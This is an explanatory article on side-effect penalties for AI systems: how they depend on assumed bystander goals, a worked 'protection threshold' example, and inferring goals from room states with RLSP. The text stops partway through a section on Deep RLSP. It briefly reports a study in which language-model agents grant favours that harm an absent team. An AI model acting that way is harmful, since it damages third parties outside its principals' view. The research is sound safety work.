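# Inferring bystanders' likely goals for side-effect penalties

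## How a side-effect penalty depends on the goals it assumes

A side-effect penalty is a term in an AI system's objective that lowers the system's reward when its actions damage things left out of its task description. Designers want one because nobody can list everything a system should leave alone. In the standard example, a robot must carry a box across a room, a vase stands on the shortest path, and the reward depends only on moving the box.

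The operator, who gives the system its task, may not be the person who minds about the vase. A bystander is any other person or agent who shares the environment and whom the system may affect. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei and colleagues described avoiding side effects as a proxy for avoiding negative externalities, which are harms to third parties: "If everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it." On this view, a broken vase is damage only if it leaves somebody worse off, so a penalty for harming bystanders has to assume something about what they want.

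In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language-model agents do favours for one another, sometimes at the expense of an absent team, which is the bystander. A penalty on favours that harm the absent team cut the rate of harm among what the paper calls trap favours from 43.9% to 24.1%. The rate at which agents granted favours also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%. To apply such a penalty, someone must be able to tell which favours do harm.

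Often nobody knows what absent bystanders are trying to do. Early methods assumed that every possible goal is equally likely. Researchers have since tried to infer a more realistic distribution over goals from the state in which people leave their surroundings, from recorded behaviour and from language models. But a realistic distribution may leave a person who has an unexpected goal with no protection, and the formulas show exactly when that happens.

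### States, rewards and value functions

Most of this work uses the reinforcement learning framework, in which a system learns from rewards how to act. The standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states S, each a full description of the environment at a given moment, and a set of actions. A transition rule gives the probability of each next state after an action, and a reward function assigns a number to each step. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less (at γ = 1 they count in full). A policy is a rule for choosing actions.

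The value function V gives the total reward an agent can expect from each state onwards:

V(s) = expected value of (next reward + γ · the one after + γ² · the one after that + …)

The Q-value Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy.

Under this definition, V doesn't have to belong to the system being designed. A person who wants to bake also has a value function, which is high in a kitchen with a working oven and low in one without. If a robot's work leaves the kitchen without a working oven, the drop in that person's V measures the harm to them.

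### From value functions to a penalty

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, turned this idea into a reward function. Their acting agent works alone until it reaches a terminal state, and only then do others use the environment. It collects its ordinary reward r along the way. On its last step, into state s′, it receives

α₁ · r(s, a, s′) + γ · α₂ · aux(s′)

The two weights, which the paper calls caring coefficients, set how much the agent's own task and the fortunes of others count. The simplest auxiliary reward is a probability-weighted sum over value functions:

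aux(s′) = Σ P(V) · V(s′)

Here P is a goal prior, the penalty's probability distribution over candidate goals. A candidate goal is one the system treats as possible for a bystander, and each has its own V. The formula doesn't specify the number of bystanders, so the Vs may each belong to a different person or all be guesses about one person.

An agent with this reward has a reason to help as well as to avoid harm. In one of the paper's kitchen tests it switched on an oven it did not need, which saved the next cook two steps. For designers who want only the avoidance of harm, the paper offers a variant that counts losses alone:

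aux(s′) = Σ P(V) · min(V(s′), V(s₀))

where s₀ is the state in which the agent started. If the agent leaves a bystander worse off than at the start, V(s′) is the smaller number and the reward falls. If it leaves the bystander better off, the minimum stays at V(s₀) and the agent gains nothing. A third version drops the averaging and takes the lowest V(s′) among all value functions with a probability above zero.

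The three versions can recommend different actions. In one gridworld, a simulated grid of squares that agents move around, six agents each want to play with a doll, and the first must decide where to leave it. It leaves the doll near the majority under the weighted sum, and minimises the distance to whichever agent is furthest away under the worst-case version. It leaves the doll where it found it under the losses-only version, because any move would make things worse for the sixth agent.

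All of this grew out of an earlier proposal by Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. Their reason for minding about side effects was that the operator may want the same system to do something else later in the same place. A robot that has broken the vase cannot afterwards put flowers in it. They therefore added to the task reward

β · D(s) · Σ F(i) · Vᵢ*(s)

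where β is the weight of the penalty, and D(s) is 1 in a terminal state and 1 − γ in any other. Future task i pays 1 for reaching one particular goal state and 0 otherwise. Vᵢ* is the value of that task to the system itself when it acts optimally, and F(i) is the probability of the task. For F they chose F(i) = 1/|S|, where |S| is the number of states. This is a uniform prior: every state of the world is as likely as any other to be what somebody wants next.

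(A fuller version also compares the outcome with a baseline, such as the system doing nothing.)

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues proved that without discounting (γ = 1), the simple future-task reward is a special case of their weighted sum, obtained by setting α₁ to 1 and α₂ to β and giving each task's value function the probability F(i). The two proposals differ in whose value functions go into the sum and with what probabilities.

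It matters a good deal whose value functions the penalty uses. In the kitchen tests, one agent cooked before another came in with its own task. The tests compared the weighted sum with a version in the style of Krakovna and colleagues, in which the first agent imagined doing the next task itself. When both agents had the same abilities, the two methods behaved identically, each spending one extra step to close the fridge so that the ingredients survived. In another test, the second cook had a peanut allergy. The agent that imagined itself in the kitchen spent one step wiping the surfaces, which would have been enough for itself but left the allergic cook unable to cook at all. The agent that used the other cook's value function spent two steps disinfecting. In a third test, a tall agent put the salt on the top shelf, which it could easily reach but its shorter successor could not.

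These experiments use small worlds, and in the kitchen tests the first agent knew the next agent's goals for certain. They measure how well the penalty works once someone has supplied the right goals.

### The protection threshold

Suppose a robot clears a shared workshop overnight. The workshop has one regular user, who has exactly one of 100 candidate goals. One is to finish a half-built birdhouse on the bench. Another is to enter in a wheelchair by the step-free door and use the tools. The robot could throw the birdhouse out with the scrap, and sparing it would reduce the task reward by 2 units. The robot could also stack its crates in front of the step-free door, and keeping them away would reduce the reward by 0.5. The penalty weight β is 10, and harming a goal lowers its value by 1, say from V(s₀) = 1 to V(s′) = 0.

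Under the losses-only formula, throwing out the birdhouse lowers the robot's reward by β × P(g) × loss, where P(g) is the prior probability that the user wants to finish it. Sparing it pays only if this penalty is larger than the cost:

β × P(g) × loss > cost

Dividing through gives the point at which the robot is indifferent:

P(g) = cost / (β × loss)

This is the protection threshold, the lowest prior probability at which the system will still accept a loss to avoid harming a goal. A uniform prior gives each of the hundred goals a probability of 0.01, so either harm carries an expected penalty of 10 × 0.01 × 1 = 0.1.

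| What the robot could spare | Cost of sparing it | Protection threshold | Expected penalty under a uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| The half-built birdhouse | 2 | 0.20 | 0.1 |
| Access by the step-free door | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.1 |

The robot bins the birdhouse and blocks the door. It has a side-effect penalty, the penalty covers both goals, and neither gets any protection.

Forecasters know this comparison as the cost-loss model. In the version used in Roulston and Smith's *The boy who cried wolf*, someone who faces a loss L with probability p has an expected loss of pL if they do nothing, so a precaution that costs C is worth taking when p exceeds C/L. The picnicker who pays for the tent is the one who would have got wet, whereas in the workshop the cost falls on the operator's task and the loss falls on somebody else. The weight β sets how much that loss counts against the cost. Alamdari,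 Klassen and colleagues (2024), in *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*, similarly interpret the caring coefficient as a budget for how much negative reward the agent will accept so that someone else can carry out their plan.

The published experiments contain thresholds of this kind, though without a name for them. In the preprint of *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) put two agents in a gridworld where each needs the only key to a factory. If the first agent returns the key, its own total goes from −24 to −25 and the second agent's from −123 to −33. The first agent therefore loses 1 and spares the second a loss of 90. P(g) is 1 because the first agent knows the second one's goal. Solving the threshold formula for the weight gives 1/90, or about 0.011. The preprint reports that the agent switches from keeping the key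 to returning it at this weight.

A second gridworld, in the published paper, shows how the threshold affects a person with an unusual need. Five agents are equally likely to want a parcel next, and each will need the key to the mail room. The acting agent can leave the key in a nearby room that two of them can enter, in a second room open to four, or in a distant common area open to all. It chooses the nearby room at a weight of 1 and the second room at 5. It walks to the common area only at 25, so that the one agent who can enter neither room can get the key. That agent has a 0.2 probability of being next, so its access is worth 1 to the acting agent at a weight of 5, and 5 at a weight of 25. The walk evidently reduces the acting agent's reward by an amount between 1 and 5.

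In the workshop, raising β above 50 would keep the door clear under the uniform prior, and raising it above 200 would save the birdhouse. But this weight applies to everything the robot touches. At β = 200, the robot expects a penalty of 2 for every object that matters to only one of the hundred goals, including offcuts and old paint tins, so its best option may be to leave the workshop uncleared. Krakovna and colleagues faced the same limit in their experiments, where they tried weights from 0.3 to 1,000 and kept the highest at which the agent could still complete its task.

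The size of the loss matters as much as the probability. If a wheelchair user loses 10 units when the door is blocked, the probability threshold for protecting the door drops to 0.005, and the agent keeps it clear even under the uniform prior. Krakovna and colleagues' tasks can't represent such differences, because each gives a reward of either 1 or 0. A designer who allows losses of different sizes has to compare them between people, and Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues concede that they have no general way to do this.

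The worst-case version seems to avoid the threshold, because it counts every goal with a probability above zero in full. In the workshop, it would make the robot spare both the birdhouse and the door, since the penalty for losing either is 10 and the robot gives up only 2.5 by sparing both. However, if the job unavoidably ruins one candidate goal, the minimum is already 0, and the robot can ruin the other ninety-nine with no further penalty.

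### When a uniform prior works

A uniform prior can still prevent some side effects. In Krakovna and colleagues' gridworlds, an agent with no auxiliary reward broke the vase every time and also pushed a box into a corner from which nobody could retrieve it. An agent with exactly computed future-task rewards and a uniform prior avoided both side effects.

The results differ because a single harm affects a much larger share of the goals in the vase world than in the workshop. Penalties add up, so the combined probability of all the goals an action damages has to exceed the threshold. In the vase world, a goal is a complete state of the grid, and breaking the vase makes roughly half of those states unreachable, because they include an intact vase. The workshop example assumes that each harm affects one goal in a hundred. If six of the hundred goals required the step-free door, their combined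 probability would be 0.06, and the robot would keep the door clear. The robot would avoid the harm to the birdhouse only if that harm affected at least twenty-one goals.

A uniform prior over goals is itself an assumption about people, usually a poor one, and the protection it gives depends on how the designer lists the goals. A designer who enters "finish the birdhouse", "paint the birdhouse" and "give the birdhouse away" as separate goals triples the weight on the birdhouse without learning anything about the user. Listing complete states of the world instead avoids such choices, but then an irreversible change that nobody minds, like throwing out a heap of sawdust, can rule out as many states as losing the birdhouse.

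### The distribution both papers left open

Krakovna and colleagues described their prior as simple. They listed the choice of F as a direction for further work and suggested that a system might learn it from human feedback. In their 2021 preprint, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues said they had not attempted to explain how to acquire a realistic distribution over value functions, represent it or compute with it. They supposed that it could come from watching the environment, from simulation or from crowdsourcing. They also warned that designers who get the distribution wrong may believe that a policy sustains people's wellbeing when it does not. In the published version, they added that an inaccurate distribution may produce behaviour that is "actually harmful".

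Progress on closing this gap has been slow. The 2024 paper from the same group restates the formulas for a robot chef in a student kitchen and also takes P(V) as given. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) has an agent imagine several value functions and penalises the average of the negative changes across them, again giving each function equal weight.

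One reason to leave the prior alone is that human oversight may not reliably teach a system to avoid side effects. Krakovna and colleagues expected the result to depend on how varied the supervised situations were and how well the system generalised from them, and they thought an automatic penalty would be more reliable. But they also proposed combining the two by starting with the automatic penalty and correcting it with human input, much as Bayesian updating revises a prior.

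### Bayes' rule and Boltzmann-rational choice

Bayes' rule turns evidence into revised probabilities. Let P(g) be the probability of goal g before an observation x, and P(x | g) the probability of seeing x if g really is the user's goal. Afterwards the probability of g is

P(g | x) = P(x | g) · P(g) / Σ P(x | g′) · P(g′)

where the sum runs over all candidate goals g′. A goal gains probability if it made the observation more likely than the candidates did on average.

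To apply the rule one needs P(x | g), and so a model of how people with a given goal behave. Perfect rationality is a bad model for this purpose. A single slip by the user would reduce the true goal to probability zero, and no later evidence could revive it. The usual choice is a Boltzmann-rational person, who chooses better actions more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of their value, but does not always choose the best. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write it in roughly this form:

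P(c | g) = exp(κ · r(c, g)) / Σ exp(κ · r(c′, g))

Here c is the option the person took, the sum runs over all the options c′ they had, and r(c, g) is the reward of an option under goal g. The coefficient κ measures how rational the person is. It replaces the paper's β, which would clash with the penalty weight. At κ = 0 the person picks at random, and as κ grows they get closer to always picking the best option. For choices made step by step, each action's Q-value replaces the reward. *Human irrationality* (2021) calls this the most popular stochastic model in reward inference.

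In the workshop, suppose the user only has time to clamp the birdhouse's freshly glued joint or sweep the floor before going home. Clamping is worth 2 more than sweeping if the goal is to finish the birdhouse, and 2 less under each of the other ninety-nine goals. With κ = 1, a user who wants the birdhouse clamps the joint with probability 0.88, and any other user does so with probability 0.12. When the robot sees the user clamp the joint, Bayes' rule raises the probability that the user wants the birdhouse from 0.01 to about 0.07, well below the birdhouse's threshold of 0.20. If the same thing happens on a second evening, the probability rises to about 0.36, and the robot spares the birdhouse.

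A robot can find evidence of what people wanted in the state they left behind, even if it was not there when they acted. Jeon and colleagues point out that shoes do not line themselves up at an entrance, so a neat row of them is evidence of what somebody wanted. Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), an algorithm that infers a person's reward function from a single state, relies on this kind of evidence.

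Jeon and colleagues derive the exponential in the Boltzmann formula for a person who settles for good enough. They assume that the person's choices fall short of the best by a fixed amount on average, and assume as little else about the person as possible (technically, they maximise entropy). *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) recounts another derivation, in which a person is at first indifferent between actions and has limited energy for finding out which ones are rewarding. The paper also lists studies that used the model to explain how people bet and which parts of an advertisement they look at.

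The model is still a simplification. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (2023), which traces it to Luce's work of 1959, criticizes it for making the probability of an action depend only on the action's true value, and not on how hard that value was to work out. People also make systematic mistakes. A user who wants to finish the birdhouse but keeps putting it off will sweep the floor every evening, and a robot that applies the formula will grow steadily more confident that the birdhouse does not matter. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) makes the general point that a model that cannot explain what people do when their reward is known cannot be used to infer the right reward from behaviour alone. The robot also usually has to guess what options the user had. If every clamp was already in use, the user's choice to sweep the floor was not evidence that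 the birdhouse didn't matter to them.

Even when the model is right, evidence for one goal lowers the probability of the others. After the two evenings of clamping, each of the other ninety-nine goals has dropped from 0.01 to about 0.0065, including the one that needs the step-free door. The weight needed to keep the door clear has therefore risen from 50 to about 77, although the user has done nothing that bears on the door except spend two evenings on something else.

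## Inferring goals from the state people have left behind

A robot that comes to the workshop for the first time has never seen the user clamp or sweep anything, so it has only the state of the room to go by. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) presents a method for this situation. Suppose Alice has lived for a while in a room with a fragile vase in the middle, and a robot arrives to find the vase intact. If Alice didn't care about the vase, she would probably have knocked it over by now while crossing the room, and if she wanted it broken, she would have broken it. Most likely she has been walking around it, so the robot should do the same.

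In the paper, Alice is also the operator. She asks the robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase. But the inference doesn't depend on who gave the task, so the person who took care of the vase could be a bystander the operator has never met.

### Effort as evidence

*Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) explains the inference in terms of effort. A vase stays intact in a busy room only if people take the trouble to avoid it, and most goals would give them no reason to. An intact vase is therefore evidence that people have one of the few goals that would. Dust settles on the vase whatever people want, so a dusty vase is not evidence that somebody likes dust.

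AIhub's *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (2021) gives the example of a visitor who walks into a room and finds an elaborate house of cards. The visitor will be careful around it because they know that it took a lot of work, and that nobody would have done that work without caring about the result. Past experience and evolution don't explain this care, since the visitor may never have seen a house of cards before and our ancestors did not come across giant ones.

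Psychologists have studied the same ability. Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger, in *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction*, propose that people work out what an unseen person was thinking by reconstructing the events that left the physical evidence. *What happened here?*, a study of children, reports evidence that children can do this even from a conspicuous lack of traces. The intact vase is evidence of this kind, because the robot's only clue is the absence of shards.

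### How RLSP works

RLSP, Shah and colleagues' algorithm for making this inference, is a form of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers the reward function that best explains observed behaviour. Ordinary IRL uses a record of what somebody did, whereas RLSP uses only the last state.

Shah and Krasheninnikov first describe a brute-force version. For every possible reward function, simulate what Alice would have done, and keep the reward functions that lead to the room as the robot found it. No computer could run this for every reward function, so RLSP restricts the rewards to a simple form:

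r(s) = θ₁ · f₁(s) + θ₂ · f₂(s) + …

The f's are features, numbers that describe the state. In the vase room, they are the number of broken vases, whether Alice is on a carpet, and whether she is at each door. The designer chooses the features by hand. Each θ is a weight that measures how much Alice likes or dislikes a feature, so learning her reward function means finding a few weights.

RLSP then assumes that Alice was Boltzmann-rational and had been acting for T steps before the robot arrived. Her probability of taking action a in state s is

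π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), where V(s) = ln Σ exp(Q(s, a))

This is the Boltzmann formula from the previous section, with V as the denominator and the rationality coefficient fixed at 1. (RLSP can't distinguish a careful person from one with strong preferences, because both would show up as larger weights.)

A history τ is a full sequence of states and actions, from the state T steps ago up to s₀, the state in which the robot starts. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of the starting state, of each of Alice's choices and of what the environment did in response. The robot saw none of this, so it adds up every history that could have led to what it sees now:

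p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ), over all histories τ that end in s₀

This sum serves as P(x | g) in Bayes' rule, where the observation x is the room and the goal g is Alice's weights. RLSP searches for the weights that maximize the sum.

It finds them by gradient ascent, which starts from a guess and repeatedly nudges each weight in whichever direction raises the logarithm of the likelihood. That direction is

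∇ ln p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | s₀, θ) · ∇ ln p(τ | θ)

For each history, RLSP works out which change to the weights would make that history more likely. It then averages these changes, counting a history more heavily if it is a more probable explanation of how the room came to look as it does. In a world without chance, the change for a single history is the features Alice collected minus the features the current weights predict she would collect from the same starting point. If a history contains fewer broken vases than predicted, that history's change lowers the weight on broken vases. When chance affects outcomes, the formula has another term to correct for luck, because Alice did not know how her actions would turn out.

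As a small example, suppose Alice had two equally long routes to her door, one of them through the vase, and that breaking the vase adds θ to her reward once. With θ at 0, the model predicts that she breaks the vase half the time. The vase is intact, so no history that fits the evidence contains a breakage, and the gradient of the log-likelihood is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. Following the gradient lowers θ, which also lowers the predicted rate of breakage. The likelihood, 1/(1 + exp(θ)), keeps rising towards 1 as θ falls, so the data alone never give a best value.

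Shah and colleagues therefore also use a Gaussian prior (a bell curve) over the weights, which makes extreme values improbable. If the prior has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, the best estimate of the weight from one intact vase is about −0.40. If Alice had to pass six vases and all are intact, the estimate is about −1.29.

Even a small world has too many histories to list. Five possible actions at each of 20 steps make about 95 trillion sequences. But many histories pass through the same states, so RLSP can calculate what it needs for each state just once per time step, working backwards in time for Alice's values and forwards for the probabilities of the states. This technique, dynamic programming, gives the exact gradient without listing the histories. It requires a list of all the states, though, so this version of the method works only in small simulated worlds. Lindner,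 Shah and colleagues later replaced the exhaustive calculation with learned models in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021).

### The room as a choice

Jeon and colleagues interpret the state of a room more directly, as a choice somebody made from all the states the room could have been in. In their example, a robot can reach its goal over a paved path or a carpet. If the carpet is pristine, people must have avoided walking on it, so the robot can infer that it should stay off the carpet too.

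Applying the Boltzmann formula to such a choice requires a reward for each state that is an option. Jeon and colleagues average the rewards of all the histories that end in the state, counting each history equally, and then take the exponential of that average. RLSP in effect takes the exponential for each history separately and adds up the results. Jeon and colleagues point out that the two calculations would agree only if the exponential were replaced by a linear function.

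The order can change which state is judged more likely. Suppose ten histories lead to state A of a room, and ten others lead to state B. One of the histories leading to A is worth 5 to Alice and the other nine are worth nothing, while each history leading to B is worth 1. In a world without chance, RLSP makes A nearly six times as likely as B, because the history worth 5 dominates the sum. The direct reading makes A about 0.6 times as likely as B, because the nine worthless histories lower the average. RLSP seems the better model of somebody who chooses one action at a time, since such a person would rarely follow the worthless histories.

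### From one estimate to a distribution

RLSP returns the single set of weights that best explains the room, but a goal prior has to give probabilities to many candidate goals. The difference matters most where the room provides no evidence. Suppose nothing in the room indicates whether Alice minds blocked doors. If RLSP starts from a bell curve centred on zero for that weight, its best estimate is zero, and the robot will behave as if it knew that she did not care.

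An appendix to Shah and colleagues' paper describes a version that produces a distribution. It uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, a standard way of drawing samples from a distribution that is too hard to calculate outright:

1. Draw a random set of weights from the prior, work out how Alice would behave with them, and multiply the likelihood of the observed state by the prior probability of the weights. Call the result p.
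2. Change the weights slightly at random and calculate the same product for the new ones, p′.
3. Move to the new weights with probability p′/p, or always if p′ is larger. Otherwise stay with the old ones.
4. Add the current weights to the list of samples and go back to step 2.

After enough rounds, the share of samples in the list that fall in each region of possible weights is about equal to that region's probability. Each sample has its own value function, so a designer could use the whole list as the penalty's goal prior, with equal probability for every entry.

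Shah and colleagues found this version slower and noisier than RLSP in initial experiments and did not test it further. They averaged the samples into one estimate, which discards the variation among samples that a penalty could use. In roughly half of the samples Alice would mind a blocked door, and in the other half she would welcome it. The losses-only formula ignores gains, so these do not cancel out. With a standard deviation of 1, the expected loss from changing such a feature by one unit is about 0.4, and a penalty weight of 10 makes the penalty 4. That is more than the robot loses by keeping the door clear or sparing the birdhouse. Unfortunately, the same calculation applies to offcuts and old paint tins if they have features of their own, so the robot may again prefer to leave the workshop uncleared.

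Shah and colleagues also suggest using the full distribution to make a robot more cautious where it is uncertain, or to have it ask Alice about features on which her inferred preferences conflict with its instructions. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski (2017), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Summary Data*, had already studied the more general problem, in which the observer gets only a summary of the behaviour, such as a final state. They present exact and approximate algorithms that infer a full distribution, and stress that knowing how uncertain the answer is matters especially when the data are this limited. Shah's later *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World* describes learning from the state as a way to form a prior belief about a person's reward, which the robot can update when it interacts with them.

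### Six evenings at the workbench

In the workshop, the half-built birdhouse is still on the bench after six evenings on which the user worked there. Suppose that a user who wants to finish it leaves it unharmed on any given evening with probability 0.95. Accidents happen, and somebody who wants it may still knock it off the bench. A user with any of the other ninety-nine goals spares it with probability 0.5, because it is in the way. The probability that it survives all six evenings is then

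- 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.735 if the user wants to finish it
- 0.5⁶ ≈ 0.016 if the user wants something else

Bayes' rule gives

P(birdhouse | survived) = 0.01 × 0.735 / (0.01 × 0.735 + 0.99 × 0.016) ≈ 0.32

The probability exceeds the birdhouse's protection threshold of 0.20, so the robot spares it. Four evenings would have raised the probability only to 0.12, and five to almost exactly 0.20.

As with the clamping, the probability of each other goal falls, here to about 0.0068, and the penalty weight needed to keep the step-free door clear rises to about 73. The goals compete for probability only because the example gives the user exactly one. RLSP gives every feature its own weight, so Alice can care about both vases and trains. But its single estimate leaves the weight of a feature without evidence at zero, so the person who needs the step-free door is no better off.

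If nobody used the bench, the birdhouse would have survived under every goal, so both likelihoods are 1 and the probability stays at 0.01. A robot that doesn't know whether anyone used the bench also learns very little. If it considers six evenings of use and none equally likely, whatever the user's goal, the probability rises only to about 0.017, and the robot throws out the birdhouse with the scrap.

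The room may also hold evidence about the door. Suppose the user stacked timber on the floor on those same six evenings. Somebody who comes in by wheelchair keeps the space in front of the door clear with probability 0.99 each evening. Anyone else does so with probability 0.8, because there is plenty of floor elsewhere. If the space is still clear after six evenings, the probability of the wheelchair goal rises from 0.0068 to about 0.024, less than half of the 0.05 needed to protect it. The clear space is weak evidence of that goal because most people keep doorways clear anyway.

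### Tests in small worlds

RLSP assumes that Alice was working towards the state the robot finds, so a robot that followed only the inferred reward would usually do nothing. To test RLSP, Shah and colleagues therefore gave the robot a task reward that left out something Alice cared about, and added the inferred reward to it. In the main tests, the robot also knew the state Alice had started from.

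They compared RLSP with three alternatives. The first follows only the task reward. The second, the deviation penalty, lowers the reward whenever the features differ from those of the starting state. The third, the reachability penalty from earlier work by Krakovna and colleagues, lowers the reward when the robot makes states harder to reach than they would have been if it had done nothing. The table shows where each method led to the right behaviour.

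| Environment | Task reward only | Deviation penalty | Reachability penalty | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the way | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Toy train | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Apples | No | No | No | Yes |
| Batteries, easy | Yes | At low weights | At low weights | Yes |
| Batteries, hard | No | No | No | Yes |
| Far-away vase | No | Yes | Yes | No |

In the room with the vase in the way, RLSP put a negative weight on broken vases. It also put a small positive weight on carpets, only because most routes to Alice's door crossed them. The robot went around the vase, as it did under both penalties.

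The next environment adds a toy train that runs around a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. Under the deviation penalty, the robot broke the train immediately, since a broken train stays where it was at the start. RLSP put a negative weight on broken trains and no weight on the train's position, which changes all the time and doesn't explain the state of the room. The reachability penalty also worked, because a broken train can't be mended.

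In the apple environment, the task reward was zero everywhere, so the robot had to infer from the room whether there was anything to do. The room had three apple trees and a basket with two apples in it, and the robot knew that the basket had been empty when Alice started. RLSP inferred that she liked apples in baskets and disliked apples on trees. The robot then harvested apples, which neither penalty gave it a reason to do.

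The battery environment has a toy train that stops if it runs for ten steps without a new battery. Alice started with two batteries, and the robot found one battery left and the train running. In the easy version, the task reward was for both keeping the train running and reaching the purple door. In the hard version, it was only for reaching the door. Both penalties count using a battery as a side effect, so a robot with either penalty solved the easy version only when the penalty weight was small, and never solved the hard version. The robot delivered the battery in both versions when it used RLSP.

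RLSP solved the battery tests, but with a partly mistaken idea of what Alice wanted. It inferred both that she wanted the train to run and that she disliked batteries, since either motive would have led her to use one up. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as a general problem with IRL, in which many different reward functions can explain the same behaviour. A single state rules out fewer of them than a full record of behaviour would. The mistake was harmless in the battery room, but elsewhere a robot that made it might throw Alice's batteries away.

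For avoiding harm alone, the reachability penalty did better than RLSP in these tests. It protected the train and the vase in both rooms without using any information about Alice. RLSP did better only where the robot had to change something, and Shah and colleagues doubt whether that is always desirable, since a robot might carry out a task it has inferred instead of the one it was given. They also designed the environments to display RLSP's properties, so the number of tests each method passed doesn't predict how often it would work in a real house.

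### The far-away vase

In the last environment, the vase is far from Alice's shortest route but on the robot's. RLSP gave broken vases a weight close to zero, and the robot walked through the vase.

This follows from the sum over histories, which lets RLSP detect a preference only if it affected what someone did. Alice started in the bottom left corner and went to her door. Breaking the vase would have taken a long detour, which she had no reason to make whether or not she liked the vase. An intact vase is therefore about equally likely either way, just as the birdhouse on an unused bench would have survived under every goal.

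The result changed when Shah and colleagues ran RLSP without Alice's starting point, treating every starting state as equally likely. Some of the possible histories then begin at the purple door, and the shortest way from there to her own door leads through the vase. If she had started there and not cared about the vase, she would probably have broken it. The intact vase is therefore evidence that she did care, and the robot avoids breaking it.

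Shah and colleagues attribute the improvement to less overfitting, since RLSP no longer relies on the few histories that fit one particular start. But if Alice did start in the corner, she never had to avoid the vase, and the robot is protecting it because of paths she did not take. A robot that learned more about her routine would go back to breaking the vase. More accurate knowledge of how people use a room can therefore reduce the protection for a bystander whose belongings are out of everyone's way.

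The uniform distribution over starting states had milder effects in the other environments. In the room where the vase is in the way, RLSP put a smaller negative weight on broken vases, because Alice never came near the vase in many of the added histories. RLSP also no longer inferred a spurious liking for carpets. In the apple environment, the basket might already have held an apple or two when Alice began, so she seemed less interested in apples, but the robot still harvested them. The robot also still delivered the battery in both versions of the battery test.

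### How long Alice has been there

RLSP also has to assume a value for T, the number of steps Alice had been acting. Shah and colleagues gave it wrong values and measured how much of the true reward the robot still earned. They used a uniform distribution over starting states in this test because, with a known starting state, RLSP often detected that Alice could not have reached the observed state from there in the assumed time.

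When the assumed time was too short, RLSP performed worse because one or two actions could have served many different goals, so it remained uncertain about what Alice wanted. When the assumed time was too long, RLSP still correctly inferred what the robot should avoid, since a vase that has survived for longer is stronger evidence of care. But it did worse at inferring tasks. For example, if Alice picked only two apples in 100 steps, she can't have wanted apples much. In the battery environment, the only remaining explanation was that Alice had waited until the 98th step to put the battery in, and hardly any reward function would lead her to do that.

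Shah and colleagues' conclusion that a wrong T does no harm holds for their tests, where at worst the robot behaves as it would with the task reward alone. But in a goal prior where raising one candidate's probability lowers the others', an overestimate can do harm. Suppose the workshop robot believes that the birdhouse has survived twelve evenings of use instead of six. The probability of the birdhouse goal rises to 0.96, and each of the other goals falls to about 0.0004. The robot would then need a penalty weight of more than 1,100 to keep the step-free door clear. If it assumes only two evenings, the birdhouse goal gets a probability of 0.035 and the robot protects nothing.

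The model also assumes that Alice's plans ended when the robot arrived, so the robot treats the state of the room as their final result. If it arrives the day before she moves house, it may infer that she prefers to keep her belongings in boxes.

### Features, dynamics and things nobody did

RLSP can only weight features that the designer has listed. If no feature records whether the step-free door is clear, the robot can't learn to keep it clear, whatever evidence the room contains. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* makes the same point about IRL in general, where features inevitably miss things that mattered to the person.

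Designers can't avoid the problem by allowing every possible reward function either. A reward of 1 for the room's exact current state and 0 for any other would then explain the room perfectly, and a robot that adopted this reward would not move even an offcut.

The robot also needs to know the dynamics of its environment, meaning how things change by themselves and in response to actions. Otherwise it can't tell what took effort, and if it doesn't know that dust settles by itself, it may decide that Alice wants her vase dusty. A robot without this knowledge could instead preserve the patterns it sees most often, but most cliffs have no warning signs, so it might stop people from putting one up. Shah and Krasheninnikov add that nobody can learn these dynamics from one state, so a robot would have to learn them while acting and revise its picture of the past as it went.

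Even with perfect features and dynamics, some preferences leave no trace because nobody had to do anything to satisfy them. Shah and colleagues give the example of breathable air. People want oxygen in the atmosphere, but it is there despite what they do, so RLSP would not infer that they want it. Shah and colleagues consider this a minor issue for household robots but a potentially important one for more capable systems. In a workshop, if the door was step-free when the user moved in, it has stayed that way without any effort from them, so the level floor is no evidence that anyone needs it.

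Shah regards RLSP as fragile because he expects slight errors in the dynamics, the features or the list of possible actions to cause large errors in the inferred reward. He thinks IRL on large amounts of recorded behaviour would probably work better in practice, but he expects bad results from a system that simply optimises the reward inferred by either method.

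## Inference from the state in larger environments and with several people

RLSP must list every state of its environment, which is impossible even for a single simulated robot with smoothly moving joints. Deep RLSP, which Lindner and colleagues published in 2021, was the first attempt to apply the idea to environments larger than small grids. It keeps RLSP's model of a single person but uses neural networks to estimate what RLSP calculates exactly.

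### Simulating backwards

Simulating the future is straightforward: choose an action, let the environment respond, and repeat. Deep RLSP does the same in reverse, using two learned models. The inverse policy takes a state and guesses which action the person has just taken. The inverse dynamics model takes the state and that action and guesses what the state was before. Alternating between them produces a possible past, with probability

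p(past | s₀, θ) = Π p(aₜ | sₜ₊₁, θ) · p(sₜ | aₜ, sₜ₊₁, θ)

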